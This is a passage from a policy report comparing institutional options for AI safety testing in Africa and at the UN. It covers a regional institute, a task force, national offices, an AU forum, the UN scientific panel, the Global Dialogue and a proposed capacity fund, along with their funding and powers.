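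African governments could probably afford a small institute, but collecting the money every year might be difficult, so foreign donors are a more likely source at first. One of the plan's co-authors worked at IDRC, which later helped fund the African Hub. Because donors' programmes end, African governments could pay the core salaries and ask donors for the processors, which are still useful if the donor leaves.

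#### A task force or national offices

Wiaterek and colleagues propose a faster approach, in which the Africa AI Council would gather existing experts into a temporary working group to advise the council and represent it at international meetings. The council would then create a permanent regional task force. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025.

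The task force could build on an existing research group. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest three organisations, including co-author Abungu's programme, ILINA. Starting with people who already do the work is sensible, but someone without a stake in the result should choose the host.

The two plans aren't really rivals, since Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the five-point plan. They differ mainly in their relationship to governments. The task force would ensure that AI models in use meet its safety standards, but neither Smart Africa nor the council is a regulator. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the council to avoid heavy regulation because it wants to encourage innovation. Without government support, the task force could publish a bad test result but couldn't stop a hospital from using the model.

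National offices could have that power. Wiaterek and colleagues expect more countries to set them up over time and run local tests, and the task force to become a place to exchange results. If all 55 AU members had a four-person office like Kenya's, salaries at the same rate would total $7.9 million a year, more than three times the estimate for the institute. Few of the offices could run a large agent test alone.

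| | African institute | Regional task force | National offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | To be decided | Africa AI Council and an existing research group | Each government |
| Likely funding | Donors at first, then member states | Donors and the council's partners | National budgets |
| Powers needed | To test and publish without approval | To set standards that governments agree to follow | To inspect systems and block unsafe purchases |
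| Main advantage | Can pool engineers and processors | Can start soonest | Can enforce a decision |
| Main weakness | Needs many governments to agree | Has no legal authority | Spreads specialists thinly |

The best arrangement is probably for a small central team to run the difficult tests and for national offices to act on the results. Kenya and two or three other countries could begin without waiting for all 55 African Union members. Each country's hospital regulator could then require any AI assistant to pass the joint test in the languages that patients there speak.

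#### The African Union forum

The AU's 2024 strategy on AI calls for an annual conference on safety and security. Segun and colleagues want the conference to become a permanent forum with a mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on AI incidents, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of Africa.

The last task would be the most valuable and the hardest. An annual meeting can agree on demands, but negotiating a contract takes months, so the forum would need permanent staff with authority to bargain. Members would also have to avoid making separate deals. Kenya would find this difficult, because Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital project there in 2024. As a more realistic first step, governments could include the same clause on local testing and publication in all their separate contracts.

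### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed on the rules for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The secretary-general chose the panel's 40 members from scientists who had applied through an open call, selecting them for their expertise while considering regional and gender balance. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

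Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can have the same nationality or the same employer, so the United States and China together can have at most four of the 40 seats. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, but the rules set no such minimum for the other members.

A member's nationality only partly indicates what they can contribute to the panel. A Nigerian professor in Canada may know a great deal about AI in Nigeria, but appointing her does not increase a Nigerian university's budget.

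The panel reviews existing research and doesn't test models itself, so it can't assess welfare algorithms in Southeast Asia if nobody has published audits of them. Paying for such audits would give the panel's members from developing countries much more to work with. Under its rules, the panel informs policy without prescribing it, so even a clear finding wouldn't oblige a company or government to act.

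#### The Geneva meeting

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Pakistan complained about who writes the safety standards, and South Africa asked for frameworks that suit developing countries. Both points were fair, but the Dialogue can't give either country a place on a standards committee or access to a model. Its co-chairs write a summary, and delegates don't vote on rules. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

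Two coalitions of civil society groups made broader demands in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They argued that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the Global South provide much of the labour, minerals, land and water. They wanted countries to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which richer countries take on more of the burden.

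The coalitions also called for public investment in computing that people around the world could use. This would help researchers who can't afford to run large models, especially if the rules reserved some processing time for safety tests. But none of the coalitions' five main demands is specifically about independent testing of AI systems, and a public data centre could be used entirely to train new ones.

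#### The capacity fund

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, writes that governments discussing the UN's role that year had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He argues that large changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War.

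António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, returned to the idea of a fund at the New Delhi summit. He asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, and it doesn't seem to have made any grants yet. In November 2026 Guterres was still urging wider access to AI's benefits, at the ASEAN summit (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*).

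Even if the fund raised the full $3 billion, little of it might reach safety researchers. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would provide about $22 million each, and many governments would spend their share on data centres and training courses. The fund's rules could reserve 1 per cent for independent testing before any donor contributes. That would provide $30 million, enough to run an African institute of the size estimated in this report for about 12 years.
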